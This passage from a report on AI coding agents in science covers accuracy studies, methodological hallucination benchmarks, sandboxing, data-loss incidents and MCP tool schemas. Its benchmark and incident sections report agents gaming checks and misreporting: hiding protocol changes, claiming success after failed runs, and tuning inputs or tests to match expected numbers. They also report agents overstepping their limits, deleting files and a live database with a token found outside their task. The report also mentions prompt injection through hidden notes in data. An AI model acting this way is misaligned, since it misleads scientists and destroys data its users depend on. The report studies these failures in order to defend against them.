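Even so, running and revising code makes agents much more accurate on well-defined tasks. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, by Galiani, López and Sosa, used 40 statistical tasks in Stata, R and Python to compare chatbots, which only wrote the script, with agents that also ran and revised it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna had a success rate of 79% as chatbots and 97% as agents, but the agents cost 3.1 to 5.0 times as much. Another version of the paper covers six models and reports a rise from 84% to 97%,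 most of which came from letting the chatbot revise its script.

This is strong evidence that feedback fixes more than trivial faults. Still, the agents removed most of the failures but only some of the wrong estimates, as one would expect if the feedback loop works mainly through error messages.

The finite element tasks were harder, and the gains were less consistent. Hamdi and colleagues compared each agent with the same model writing the program in a single attempt. Over 102 combinations of model and task, SimpleAgent succeeded more often on 41 and less often on 12. With a second harness, OpenHands, the counts were 31 and 18, partly because many runs exhausted their budget. For Claude Opus 5, the chance that at least one of three attempts was correct rose from 90.6% to 96.5% with SimpleAgent. The chance that all three were correct, which matters more to a scientist who cannot independently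 tell which attempt is right, rose from 65.9% to 77.1%.

### Methodological hallucination

*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of departures from protocol. It defines a *methodological hallucination* as a silent violation of constraints set before the experiment that lets the code run but undermines its scientific logic. According to the paper, earlier research agents, such as The AI Scientist (2024), had no way to check for such violations.

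The ABE-Ralph framework has an agent reproduce a published machine-learning experiment under a contract, a structured text file that lists the paper's claims, datasets, essential components, comparison methods and expected results, along with limits on computing time. If a run crashes, the agent may change only settings that leave the experiment intact. After a memory error, for example, it may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink them from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64.

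Three checks follow the run:

- The numerical check tests whether the method still beats the comparison method, as it did in the paper, and whether its score is close enough to the published one: |new score − published score| ÷ |published score| ≤ tolerance.
- In the semantic check, a language model compares the code, logs and report with the paper's claims, looking for shortcuts such as a result typed into the script.
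- The structural check parses the program and looks for the components that the contract lists as essential.

A run has to pass all three, but the algorithms in the paper's appendix are weaker than this description. The numerical one only checks that the results file has entries for each dataset and for the method; it does not compare scores.

Yu and colleagues ran 30 reproductions in 12 areas of machine learning. They report that 93% executed robustly, but only 13 of the 30 passed every check. Many of the other 17 had several faults. Sixteen stopped before finishing all the required work, six made undisclosed changes to the protocol, and five left out or compromised a core part of the method. Four reversed the original paper's conclusion because they ran at too small a scale, and two saved correct results under unexpected names.

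One agent was meant to test a pretrained version of PEGASUS, a text-summarisation model. The download failed, so the agent trained the model from scratch on 50,000 samples. It finished behind two rival models, the opposite of the published ranking. Another agent had to test a learning method on simulated tasks of continuous movement. All nine of those runs crashed, but the agent claimed success based on a simpler task.

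The figure of 17 overstates the problem, since five of those runs were merely incomplete or had misnamed files. But in 11 of the 30 runs, more than a third, the agent had compromised the method or changed the protocol. Under the one contract printed in full, the agent had 18 hours on a laptop graphics card to produce a reduced-scale reproduction, so some cuts were unavoidable, but the agents were at fault for not reporting them. The labels come from the framework's own checks, so they cannot show how many violations it missed.

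The team also compared ABE-Ralph with other systems, using its own composite score out of 100. ABE-Ralph scored 58.8 and Claude Code 51.0, although Claude Code had the same constraints in its prompt. In a separate test, the full framework averaged 44.2. Removing the semantic check lowered that average by 5.5 points, removing the structural check by 1.6, and removing the numerical check by only 0.7. Agents could apparently produce plausible numbers even when they had not followed the method.

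### Reproducing findings in materials science

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, tested agents in a field that relies on long, specialised calculations. Their benchmark, AutoMat, contains 85 claims, mostly about a specific number or comparison, from ten papers. The agent receives the claim, the paper and any code or data that experts judged necessary, and has up to 72 hours on a powerful computer. A separate AI evaluator then scores the attempt from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's step-by-step procedure, which the agent does not have. A score of 4 or 5 counts as success.

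The best of five configurations, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, succeeded on 53% of the claims, and the weakest, Codex with GPT-5.4, on 23%. Success depended heavily on whether the agents received the original code, models or datasets. With these, the configurations succeeded on 37% to 71% of claims. When the agents had to reconstruct the procedure from the paper, every configuration except the one with Opus scored close to zero. Understanding the claim was rarely the obstacle. In a side test, a model that could read the files but not run anything identified the expected result for 73 of the 85 claims, but it often missed settings that the calculation needed.

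The evaluator also labelled the reasons for failure, and one run could have several.

| Type of failure | Example | Share of runs, lowest to highest configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete procedure | Skipping a required simulation step | 41.2% to 65.9% |
| Departure from the method | Wrong units, or testing on the training data | 18.8% to 31.8% |
| Resource or execution failure | Running out of memory or time | 14.1% to 40.0% |
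| Overconfident assessment | Declaring success despite large errors | 7.1% to 21.2% |
| Circular reasoning | Copying the paper's values into the code | 4.7% to 22.4% |
| Undertraining or simplification | Training for 50 rounds instead of 3,000 | 2.4% to 11.8% |

Not all of these failures were silent, so the failure rate overstates the rate of silent failure. In one run, the agent needed data files for bromine, caesium and lead. It assumed that all three had the same version number, searched for two files that did not exist, and reported that the claim could not be reproduced. That conclusion was wrong, but a scientist reading it would know that the agent had no result. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

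The benchmark counted a more troubling case as a success. The claim was that a model for predicting alloy phases was about 89% accurate on test samples within a certain temperature range. The agent had not identified which of 35 input columns held the temperature. It used the wrong one, tried several ranges and kept the combination whose accuracy was closest to the published figure. This gave 88.94% accuracy on 8,411 samples selected by the wrong property. The evaluator scored the work 4 out of 5, although the agent had matched the number without testing the claim.

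### Making the code stop

Programmers often write code that catches errors and continues with a default value. *Writing scientific code using agents* (2025), a guide from the cancer research centre Fred Hutch, explains that this suits a web server, which should keep running, but is dangerous in science. Models learn the habit because most programmers consider it good practice. The guide therefore includes a standing instruction to the agent that code "must fail immediately when expected conditions aren't met", with no silent fallbacks.

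The hydrologist's script could stop with an error if any year had fewer than 365 readings, making the silent failure visible and giving the debugging loop a message to work with. The agent might still respond by dropping the incomplete years, so the instruction should also specify which problems it must report instead of solving. Unlike the defences that follow, this one is advice from practice and is not supported by test results in this report.

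### Known answers and physical laws

Another defence is to run the program on a case whose answer is already known. For example, an artificial record of a river with a constant flow of 50 cubic metres a second from a basin of 2,000 square kilometres must give a runoff of 789 millimetres. This test would catch a unit error but not the missing winter days, because the artificial record has no gaps. To catch those, the hydrologist would need a second test record, with a known low winter flow and some winter readings removed.

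Scientists can also catch some wrong answers by testing for *invariants*, properties that any correct answer must have. Many come from conservation laws. Over many years, a basin cannot normally lose more water to its river than it receives as rain. A wrong answer can still satisfy an invariant. The two rainfall figures above, 1,020 and 1,200 millimetres, both exceed the runoff of 789 millimetres, so the wrong one passes this test too.

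Agents write such tests themselves, often badly. Hamdi and colleagues examined all 249 incorrect programs that agents had submitted through the two harnesses. In 73.1% of them, the agent's tests left out relevant conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. In 70.3% of the 249, the agent took general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, as proof that the numbers were right.

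In 28.5% of cases, the test shared an error with the program. For example, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same misinterpretation to work out the expected answers, so the tests passed. In 12.0%, the agent adjusted the test or its interpretation to fit the program's output. Some tests were too loose to fail. One allowed an error larger than the movement it was meant to measure, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. These percentages are approximate because AI judges assigned the labels and disagreed on 145 of the 249 cases, which another model then settled.

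### Ready-made checks

If agents write poor tests, experts could supply better ones. Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rules to Tools*, turned written scientific requirements into checks that an agent can run on its program as often as it likes. For a differential equation of the form Lu = f, where L stands for the operations applied to the unknown u, a check can put the program's solution back into the equation and measure what is left over:

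residual = size of (Lu − f) ÷ (size of Lu + size of f)

An exact solution has zero residual, but a solution computed on a grid has a small one even when the program is correct. This check therefore reports the size of the residual and leaves the agent to interpret it.

In the main experiment, agents had to repair 15 faulty research programs, with two attempts at each. All the agents had written requirements and could run their own Python tests, and some also had ready-made checks. Agents without the checks completed 26 of 30 repairs and those with them completed 29, a difference too small to rule out chance. In a separate comparison on 12 tasks, each group completed 13 of 24.

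The checks flagged only 3 of the 15 starting programs, although all 15 were faulty. On two of the three tasks where the group with checks did better, the checks had found nothing wrong at the start. The experiment does not show what happens when agents have no written requirements, and a scientist's request may contain few. The checks had a clearer benefit on a set of differential equations, where the agents that had them wrote 31.2% less text and did about equally well.

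Holbrook and colleagues gave two Claude models an automatic checker for LAMMPS scripts. The checker examined the syntax and then ran the first ten steps of the simulation. Five of the six scripts the models produced were fully correct, including one for the impact task. The sixth passed every automatic check, but its simulated box was 3.3 times too large in each direction, which made its volume about 36 times too large. To notice the error, a person would have had to look at the simulated system or its physical properties.

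### A separate tester or judge

A separate agent can check the work without having made the same assumptions. In an exploratory experiment, Hamdi and colleagues paired a coder with a tester. The tester wrote tests from the task description and could run the coder's program but not read its source code. It kept its tests from one version to the next, and only it could submit the final program. With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, and the chance that three attempts would all succeed was 88.8%. When each model worked alone and wrote its programs in one pass, Astra reached 68.8% on that measure and Fable 79.4%.

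In one run with the roles reversed, Fable wrote a program for a material that stretches like rubber, and its results matched a known solution almost perfectly. Astra, the tester, tried other loads and shapes and found failures, which led Fable to correct one calculation. Astra then moved every point on the boundary by the same amount. The interior should have moved with the boundary but did not, and Fable traced the fault to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the independent evaluation.

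It is unclear from this experiment how much of the gain came from separating the roles, because Hamdi and colleagues did not test Astra or Fable as single agents that could run and revise their own code, and the pair also had more chances to make corrections. There is some reason to choose the tester separately, though. Fable was the best at writing programs, but when models wrote only tests, 49.9% of its tests accepted correct programs and rejected faulty ones, compared with 82.6% of Astra's.

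*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) reports the largest effect. One agent turns the request into a specification of the equations, boundary conditions, required outputs and acceptable error. Before another agent runs the simulation, a judge agent checks that the problem has a single, stable solution and that the chosen method approaches it as the grid becomes finer. After the run, the judge estimates the remaining error and checks the result against physical constraints. The judge can send the work back up to three times. In one medical imaging example, the system without the judge treated a 180-degree scan as a 360-degree one, which produced images with doubled edges.

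Yang reports that the judge cut silent failures from 42% to 1.5% across 134 cases, but the paper also gives 42% as the error rate on the 12 problems used to design the judge's checks. Better evidence comes from 72 problems that 12 outside scientists submitted from their own research. A coordinator with no ties to Yang's company collected all of them before any were run. The system solved 53% of these problems without the judge and 89% with it. On the 24 hardest, it solved 29% without the judge and 79% with it. Yang is the sole author and works for the company that built the system, so replication by another group would be valuable.

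Judges also make mistakes. AutoMat's evaluator gave exactly the same score as a human expert on 31 of 40 runs, and it had the expert's procedure to work from, which a judge checking new research would not have. Yang's error estimates hold only if the specification is correct, and a language model writes the specification too. If the hydrologist doesn't mention missing days in the request, the specification may treat the shortened record as complete, and the judge could then certify 884 millimetres.

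## What generated code can damage, and how its execution is contained

Generated code runs with the user's own permissions, so a script from the hydrologist's agent could delete the basin's gauge records, submit jobs to the university's supercomputer or log in to a colleague's server with a stored password. Kitchin (2025), in *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs*, demonstrates this harmlessly with a short Python script, written by a model, that created a second file of commands and ran it with all of the user's permissions.

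Telling the agent not to delete anything may make an accident less likely, but it doesn't change these permissions, and only they limit how much damage an accident can do.

### Routes to harm

Agents sometimes delete or overwrite files by accident. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude was renumbering pages for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, when it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered the files from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach. Cross also describes a September case in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. The computer had a directory junction, a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another, and the agent misread where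 the test copy ended.

There is little public evidence of agents destroying research data. The closest case comes from a single blog, The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*. On July 19, 2026, Claude Code was clearing temporary files for the Mythic Society in Bengaluru, which documents old stone inscriptions, when a faulty command began deleting files across the computer. The deletion ran for four minutes. The agent tried twice to stop it, but a safety check meant to keep agents from interfering with running programs blocked both attempts, and the project's director had to shut the system down by hand. The blog's headline puts the loss at five years of data, but the figure in its text is about 15% of the society's records. Many of the lost photographs were the only ones of their sites.

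Agents can also use credentials they find on the machine, such as passwords and access tokens. An access token is a string of characters that lets one program log in to another, and is unrelated to the text tokens in a language model. People often store credentials in ordinary files so that programs can run unattended, and any script running under the same account can usually read those files.

Installing packages is risky because a package can run its publisher's code as soon as a script installs or loads it. Models sometimes invent software names. When Kitchin asked a model for a script to control a new instrument without giving it the documentation, the model made up a class and two functions with plausible names. An invented function only makes the script crash, but if a model invents a package name, someone may already have published malicious code under that name, and the installation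 then succeeds. A lock file doesn't protect against this because it would record the malicious package like any other.

An attacker may not need to publish any software. Agents read web pages, papers and data files, and a model can mistake text in them for instructions from the user. A note hidden in a downloaded dataset could, for instance, direct the hydrologist's agent to send unpublished files to an outside address. This is called *prompt injection*, and *AI Agents on HPC*, Aalto Scientific Computing's guide for users of a Finnish university's computing cluster, lists it as a risk.

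Data can leak without an attacker too. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to start a project by copying a settings file from an older one, and then asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The settings file contains a private key, which the agent publishes with everything else. Adam and colleagues saw this happen with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. Data also leaves the user's computer because the model usually runs on a company's servers, and the harness has to send it file contents, command output and error messages. Aalto warns that the company may keep this material, for up to five years at Anthropic and 30 days at OpenAI. Scientists may not be allowed to share patient records or embargoed data in this way.

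On a shared supercomputer, an agent can disrupt other people's work with commands that would be harmless on a laptop. *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, guidance from the US atmospheric research centre NSF NCAR, gives the example of searching a large tree of folders. The search sends many requests to the servers that keep track of files, which slows storage for every user. An agent may also start heavy calculations on the login nodes, the few machines through which everyone connects, or submit jobs in a loop until it has used up much of the project's computing time.

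Generated code can also control laboratory equipment. Kitchin's instrument, Claude-Light, is a coloured lamp with a light sensor that students operate over the internet, so a bad command does little harm. It lets people practise automation before they try it in larger laboratories with more expensive equipment. Kitchin warns that generated code could damage an instrument, accidentally or deliberately. A backup can restore a deleted file but not a broken instrument or a used-up sample, so the controller of a valuable instrument should itself reject unsafe settings, whichever program sends them.

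### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a business that makes software car-rental companies use for reservations and customer records, in nine seconds. The same thing could happen to research groups, which also rent servers and keep access tokens in files. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account, written while the data still seemed lost.

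The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a mismatch between credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. By Crane's account, four weaknesses turned this into the loss of the live database:

1. The agent found an access token in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token to manage the company's web addresses.
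2. The token gave access to everything in the account, including the power to delete volumes.
3. Railway deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation.
4. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared with it. The newest separate backup was three months old.

Railway's account differs in places. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, that customers could already create tokens limited to a single project, but concedes that the broadest tokens were the easiest to create. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older API endpoint that had no such delay. Abdelwahab also says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies off site for disaster recovery.

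For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS went back to the three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway confirmed the recovery in an email to Live Science, reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than Crane's post suggested.

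When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only the test version would be affected, and that it had broken its instructions. Live Science notes that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, so the "confession" is weak evidence of why the agent acted. But the agent did have instructions against destructive commands, and they did not stop it. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that the systems an agent acts on have to enforce the limits. The incident supports this, since a token valid only for the test version would have made the request fail, and a 48-hour delay would have let Crane undo the deletion. Railway has since added the delay to the route the agent used.

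### Filters, containers and virtual machines

Some defences filter code before it runs, for example by searching a script for commands that delete files or open network connections. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* warns that malicious code can usually get past such filters. A filter that blocks one Python module may miss another that does the same job, or a trusted package that calls the blocked module internally. A command that looks harmless can also do damage when it runs. According to The CyberSec Guru, the Mythic Society's command appeared to affect only temporary folders, but it became dangerous because a value the computer filled in was blank. Filters catch some careless mistakes but should not be the only barrier.

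A sandbox instead restricts what the code can do as it runs, so nobody has to predict its behaviour by reading it. Containers are a common choice, and the hydrologist might already use one to preserve the software versions. A container also hides the rest of the computer from the script, which can normally delete only the container's own files and those in any folders the user has shared with it. However, containers share the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw in that core could let code escape.

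Kitchin considers containers impractical for code that needs local data. Sharing the data folder with the container gives the code access to the data, but exposes the folder to the script. Adam and colleagues similarly object that isolation confines a program's useful effects along with its harmful ones. For example, an agent cannot update a shared database from a container that cannot reach it.

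A virtual machine gives stronger isolation because it runs its own copy of the operating system. NVIDIA recommends small, fast-starting virtual machines as more robust than filters, but notes that they take computing resources and engineering work. They also protect only data that the user has not given them access to. The Mythic Society's agent was working in a lightweight virtual machine that ran Linux on a Windows computer, but the deletion still reached the Windows drives because the virtual machine had access to them.

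NVIDIA's alternative is to run generated Python in the user's web browser, which already stops web pages from reading local files without permission. This works well for drawing a plot and uses fewer server resources than running the code there. It would work poorly for a long simulation or a dataset too large for the browser.

Scientists can add narrower restrictions to any of these:

| Restriction | What it stops | What still gets through |
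|---|---|---|
| Read-only data | Deleting or changing the originals | Copying them elsewhere, or damaging other files |
| Blocked network | Sending data out, downloading packages, contacting a hosting company | Damage to local files |
| Short-lived credentials with narrow permissions | Using an old token, or using one for an unrelated purpose | Misuse within the permitted task while the token is valid |
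| Limits on memory, time and number of processes | Programs that take over a shared machine | Quick actions, such as a single deletion |

For the runoff calculation, the hydrologist could download the discharge records first and then have the agent do the analysis with the network switched off. The records would be read-only, and the script could write only to an output folder. The calculation doesn't require access to the hydrologist's other files or passwords.

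### ADEPT's sandbox

*ADEPT* (George, Bilbao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines several of these restrictions and teaches scientists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to build agents. The system divides the agent's tools among three servers. One handles general tasks such as looking up proteins and chemicals in public databases, another does heavy calculations, and the third only runs code the agent has written. There, Google's nsjail program runs each script in a separate process with no network access and strict resource limits. The agent cannot run commands directly on the host computer because it can only call predefined tools.

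The team tested the sandbox by having it attempt six forbidden actions, once each:

- sending a web request
- opening a direct network connection
- reading a protected system file
- writing to the administrator's folder
- starting a network program
- using a huge amount of memory

All six attempts failed, as intended. But the web request failed because the sandbox lacked the necessary Python library, so it didn't test the network block. Several other attempts returned only a generic error or no output. Six attempts are also too few to show how well the sandbox would resist a skilled attacker. George and colleagues say that the sandbox limits the damage malicious packages can do but does not protect against them, and that it does not restrict the tools on the other two servers.

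Tools outside a sandbox need their own limits, partly because their descriptions can be incomplete. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that records usage statistics although its description mentions only writing files. They propose analysing each tool's code in advance to list its effects, such as writing a file or contacting a network. This analysis cannot determine which file a later request will name, so on its own it would have to reject any tool that might write to the wrong place. They therefore add a small sandbox around each effect, which checks the actual file or address against the rules for that request. The agent could then write to a project folder but not to system settings. They have built a prototype and tried it on one existing tool server.

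### Checking a sequence of actions

In the leaked-key example, the user had asked for a settings file to be copied and a project to be published. A check that considers one action at a time could reasonably approve each. *SciTrace*, a safety system for research agents, judges each tool call together with all the earlier ones.

One part of the system keeps a running five-grade risk level as the agent moves from planning to experiments, writing and review, so a warning at one stage carries over to the next. Another part examines each proposed tool call before it runs. If the sequence of calls as a whole looks dangerous, this part sends feedback that steers the agent towards a safer alternative.

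The developers tested SciTrace on 240 high-risk research tasks and 120 tasks with risky tool use, spread across six fields. It caught 63 (78.8%) of the 80 harmful sequences that single-step checks miss. It did worst in information science, where it caught 9 of 14. On the model Qwen2.5-72B, the rate of safe tool calls was 40.2% without protection, 78.1% with the earlier system SafeScientist and 92.5% with SciTrace. Adding only SciTrace's sequence check to SafeScientist raised the rate to 89.7%, so that check accounts for most of the improvement over SafeScientist.

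This is good evidence that the order and combination of actions carry information that single-step checks miss. It's less clear how well SciTrace would work in an ordinary laboratory. The four models tested are much older than today's. The project page gives no false-alarm rate, and scientists would soon abandon a system that kept blocking routine chemistry. SciTrace also relies on a language model's reasoning, so it cannot rule out an action the way blocking network access can, and 17 of the 80 harmful sequences in the test got past it.

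### Approval and its cost

The harness can also ask for a person's approval before taking an irreversible action. Crane wants a confirmation that the agent cannot complete, such as a text message to the owner. Railway's 48-hour delay provides a similar safeguard with less interruption, since the owner only has to act if something has gone wrong.

Approval prompts become less useful as they become more frequent. Adam and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, where people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention, and note that users may not understand the command they are approving. Kitchin advocates reading generated code before running it, but doubts that this is practical for hundreds of calls or very long programs. Such review also means that the agent can work only while someone is available. Adam and colleagues expect users to disable a strict sandbox with no network access as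 soon as it gets in their way. These are experts' judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that a slightly weaker restriction may protect more people if they leave it on.

Several supercomputing centres nevertheless rely on approval. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy lets an agent run commands only if the user has explicitly approved them. It prohibits unattended agents, agents that submit jobs independently and agents that start other agents. Under these rules, the hydrologist would have had to approve each of the three runoff scripts before it ran. The University of Utah's computing centre, CHPC, also requires approval of commands, and its staff must approve any outside tools. NSF NCAR tells users not to turn on the automatic mode that many agents offer.

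Centres also hold users responsible for what an agent does. A draft *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, says that every command runs under the user's personal account. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* holds people accountable for an agent's commands as if they had typed them, though it acknowledges that an agent can issue commands faster than anyone can read them. Such a rule gives users a reason to be careful, but it cannot stop a command they don't notice.

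The University of Southern California tries to require user approval only for commands that need it. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, last updated in July 2026, describes three layers of protection around Claude Code and Codex. The first is a file of cluster rules, which the agent receives only as guidance. The second is a set of fixed permissions that forbid some actions outright, such as reading the user's private login keys. The third is a small program that checks each proposed command, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user, and logs the outcome. Editing a file needs no approval, but submitting a job does. The program blocks attempts to delete another group's shared data even where the ordinary file permissions would allow it.

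The centre's staff tested this program with hundreds of made-up commands, without running any of them, and then tried the agents on more than 60 realistic tasks. They acknowledge that users can still install their own copy of an agent without these settings. Closing that gap requires network and credential controls, which apply to every program on the cluster.

### Wrong results and exposed data

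Containing the code does not make its results correct. George and colleagues ran ADEPT 11 times on the same request, which included calculating the molecular weight of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Ten runs gave between 560.27 and 560.63 grams per mole, and one gave 574.63. The formula in that run had an extra carbon atom and two extra hydrogens, so it described a different molecule, although George and colleagues attribute the outlier to an alternative chemical representation of the drug. The calculation did nothing that the sandbox was meant to block. Even the strictest sandbox would likewise have allowed the hydrologist's script to drop the winter days.

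A restriction can lead to a wrong result if the agent works around it. With the network blocked, an agent might substitute something else for a missing download, as happened in the PEGASUS reproduction. The harness should therefore list the unavailable resources for the agent and require it to report anything it could not obtain.

Data that the task has to change also remains exposed. If the hydrologist asks the agent to correct errors in the gauge records, the script needs permission to write to them, and a sandbox cannot distinguish a good correction from a bad one. It is safer to have the agent edit a copy, and to compare the copy with the original before replacing it. The hydrologist should also keep a backup that the agent's account and credentials cannot reach, like the version history that saved Baude's lecture notes.

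## How a curated execution layer works

With a curated execution layer, the agent chooses among operations that experts have already tested, and supplies the settings. This differs from a sandbox, which limits what generated code can reach but still lets the agent write it.

### From free-form code to fixed tools

Many systems lie between unrestricted code and a fixed set of operations. In *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) sort the agents built by particle physicists into four designs.

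| Design | What the agent writes | What the model still decides | What needs checking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form code | Programs and commands | The method, the code and the order of steps | All the new code, on every run |
| Structured handoff | Programs, with intermediate results in a fixed format | The same, except the format | All the new code, on every run |
| Fixed backend | Settings or commands for established software | The settings and the order of runs | The settings and how the runs fit together |
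| Tool-constrained | Calls to named tools | The tools, their arguments and their order | Whether the calls suit the question and fit together |

With a structured handoff, the hydrologist might require one agent to pass the cleaned river record to another as a table with columns for date, discharge and data quality. The harness can reject a table with a missing column, but it cannot check whether the code filled the columns correctly. With a fixed backend, the agent might write a settings file for an established river-flow simulator. Nobody has to review the simulator's equations again, though a wrong setting still gives a wrong answer.

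Of the 31 entries in Menzo and colleagues' table, 19 leave most of the scientific code to the agent; 12 of these use free-form code and seven use structured handoffs. Of the remaining entries, eight have callable tools and four have fixed backends.

A fixed operation isn't always the better choice. *HEPTAPOD* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool-based system for particle-physics simulations that also lets the agent write code. The team makes an operation into a tool if it recurs across many analyses, has stable inputs and outputs, wraps outside software, must give identical results every time, or should be checkable from the call alone. A one-off plot for a single study meets none of these conditions, so the agent writes the code for it. Someone then has to check the generated code again on each run, a burden the team calls "verification debt".

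### One call, from request to log

Suppose the hydrologist's institute has packaged the runoff calculation as a tool and offers it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a harness find tools and call them. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers this, each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a *schema*, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments it accepts. The harness puts all three into the model's prompt. The runoff tool's schema has four arguments:

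| Argument | Type | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| gauge | Text | A gauge number in the archive |
| first_year | Whole number | 1950 to 2025 |
| last_year | Whole number | 1950 to 2025 |
| missing_days | Text | "stop" or "estimate" |

The hydrologist asks for the mean annual runoff from 1991 to 2020. The model replies with the tool's name and a proposed value for each argument, including "drop" for missing_days. MCP requires the server, the program that offers the tool, to validate all inputs. The server rejects "drop" and returns an error that lists the two allowed values.

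MCP distinguishes this kind of error from a fault in the request itself, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The harness should return an error about an argument's value to the model, which can often correct it. Here the model changes "drop" to "estimate" and the call passes.

The server then runs the calculation with a *pinned* version of the tool, meaning one exact release with exact versions of its dependencies. In their September paper, Menzo and colleagues call this a versioned scientific operation if the code, the interface that the agent sees and any outside software all have fixed versions. MCP doesn't guarantee fixed versions. Its tool definition has no version field, and a server may change its list of tools over time, so the institute has to record the version itself.

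The tool returns named fields instead of a paragraph of text: a runoff of 789 millimetres, the number of days it estimated, its own version and a checksum of the discharge file. If a tool has an output schema, the server must return results that match it. Finally, the harness logs the request, the rejected call, the accepted call and the result. The hydrologist can see from one word in the log how the tool treated the missing days, without reading code.

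### Rejecting a bad call or preventing it

The server in this example checks the call after the model has written it. Menzo and colleagues call such systems *valid by rejection*. HEPTAPOD works this way. Each of its tools is a Python class whose schema separates scientific choices, such as the number of collisions to simulate, from details such as folder locations. The agent supplies the choices, and the harness fills in the details without showing them to the agent. Before a tool's code runs, HEPTAPOD checks the type of every argument and returns a structured error if any type is wrong.

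A schema can also set physical limits. dos Reis and Dravid (2026), in *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, built a server with 30 tools for controlling electron microscopes. It accepts stage tilts between −80° and 80° and exposures between 0.001 and 60 seconds. As a test, they told an agent to tilt the stage to 95°. The server rejected the agent's call with an error stating that the angle "must be ≤ 80", and nothing reached the microscope software. The agent reported the rejection and suggested an angle within the range.

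The microscope was simulated, as in all the paper's tests. dos Reis and Dravid call the result "bounded execution" and say it is not safety, which also requires hardware interlocks, limits on specimen damage and human approval. For example, a 60-second exposure is valid under the schema even if it would destroy a delicate sample.

*Valid-by-construction* systems prevent the model from writing an invalid call. As the model generates each token, the software sets the probability of any token that can't continue a valid call to zero. When the model reaches missing_days, it can write only "stop" or "estimate", even if "drop" has the highest score. This avoids wasted attempts, but the company or server running the model has to support it. It can also hide the fact that the model would otherwise have chosen a forbidden value. A system that rejects invalid calls after they are written keeps the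 attempted "drop" in its log, whereas constrained generation produces only a permitted value.

The September survey lists HEPTAPOD as valid by construction. According to the July version of the HEPTAPOD paper, some model providers can constrain generation in this way, but HEPTAPOD does not rely on it, so that it can work with any provider. HEPTAPOD runs its own check in either case.

Neither approach catches a call that has the right form but the wrong content. If the hydrologist's agent enters the number of a gauge on a neighbouring river, the call is still valid. Some systems also check values, for example that a mass is not negative or that a particle reaction conserves electric charge. These checks can catch impossible requests, but a request for the wrong gauge would pass because that gauge exists.

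### Equal arguments, equal results

Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026), in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, give a formal argument for why tools should make results repeatable. They describe free-form analysis as a random function:

Rᵢ = f(D, P, τ, sᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the result of run i, D is the data, P is the prompt, τ is the temperature and sᵢ is the random seed for that run. The data and prompt can stay the same while the result changes, because the model makes up the method anew each time. With a *typed tool*, meaning one with a strict schema, the work has two steps:

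x = m(D, P, S)

R = T(D, x)

The model m first reads the data D, the prompt and the schema S, and chooses the arguments x. The tool T then calculates the result, T(D, x). If two runs use the same data and arguments, the result is the same, whichever model chose the arguments.

This conclusion depends on two conditions. One is that the tool is deterministic, which a schema doesn't ensure. If a simulation uses random numbers, its seed must be fixed or passed as an argument. HEPTAPOD's tool for the simulation program Pythia accepts a seed but doesn't require one. A tool that downloads the latest river records may also return a different result for the same arguments, because D has changed.

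The other condition is that the model chooses the same arguments each time. Server load and sampling can still change its choice, as they can change any text it writes. A narrow schema helps by leaving the model less to choose. Adamidis and colleagues' tool for electron-microscope images normally takes just three arguments: the file, the magnification and whether to measure particles. But the model reads the magnification from a label on the image, and the schema requires only that this argument be text. If the model misread ×40,000 as ×4,000, the type check alone would not catch the error.

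### FORTHought's test

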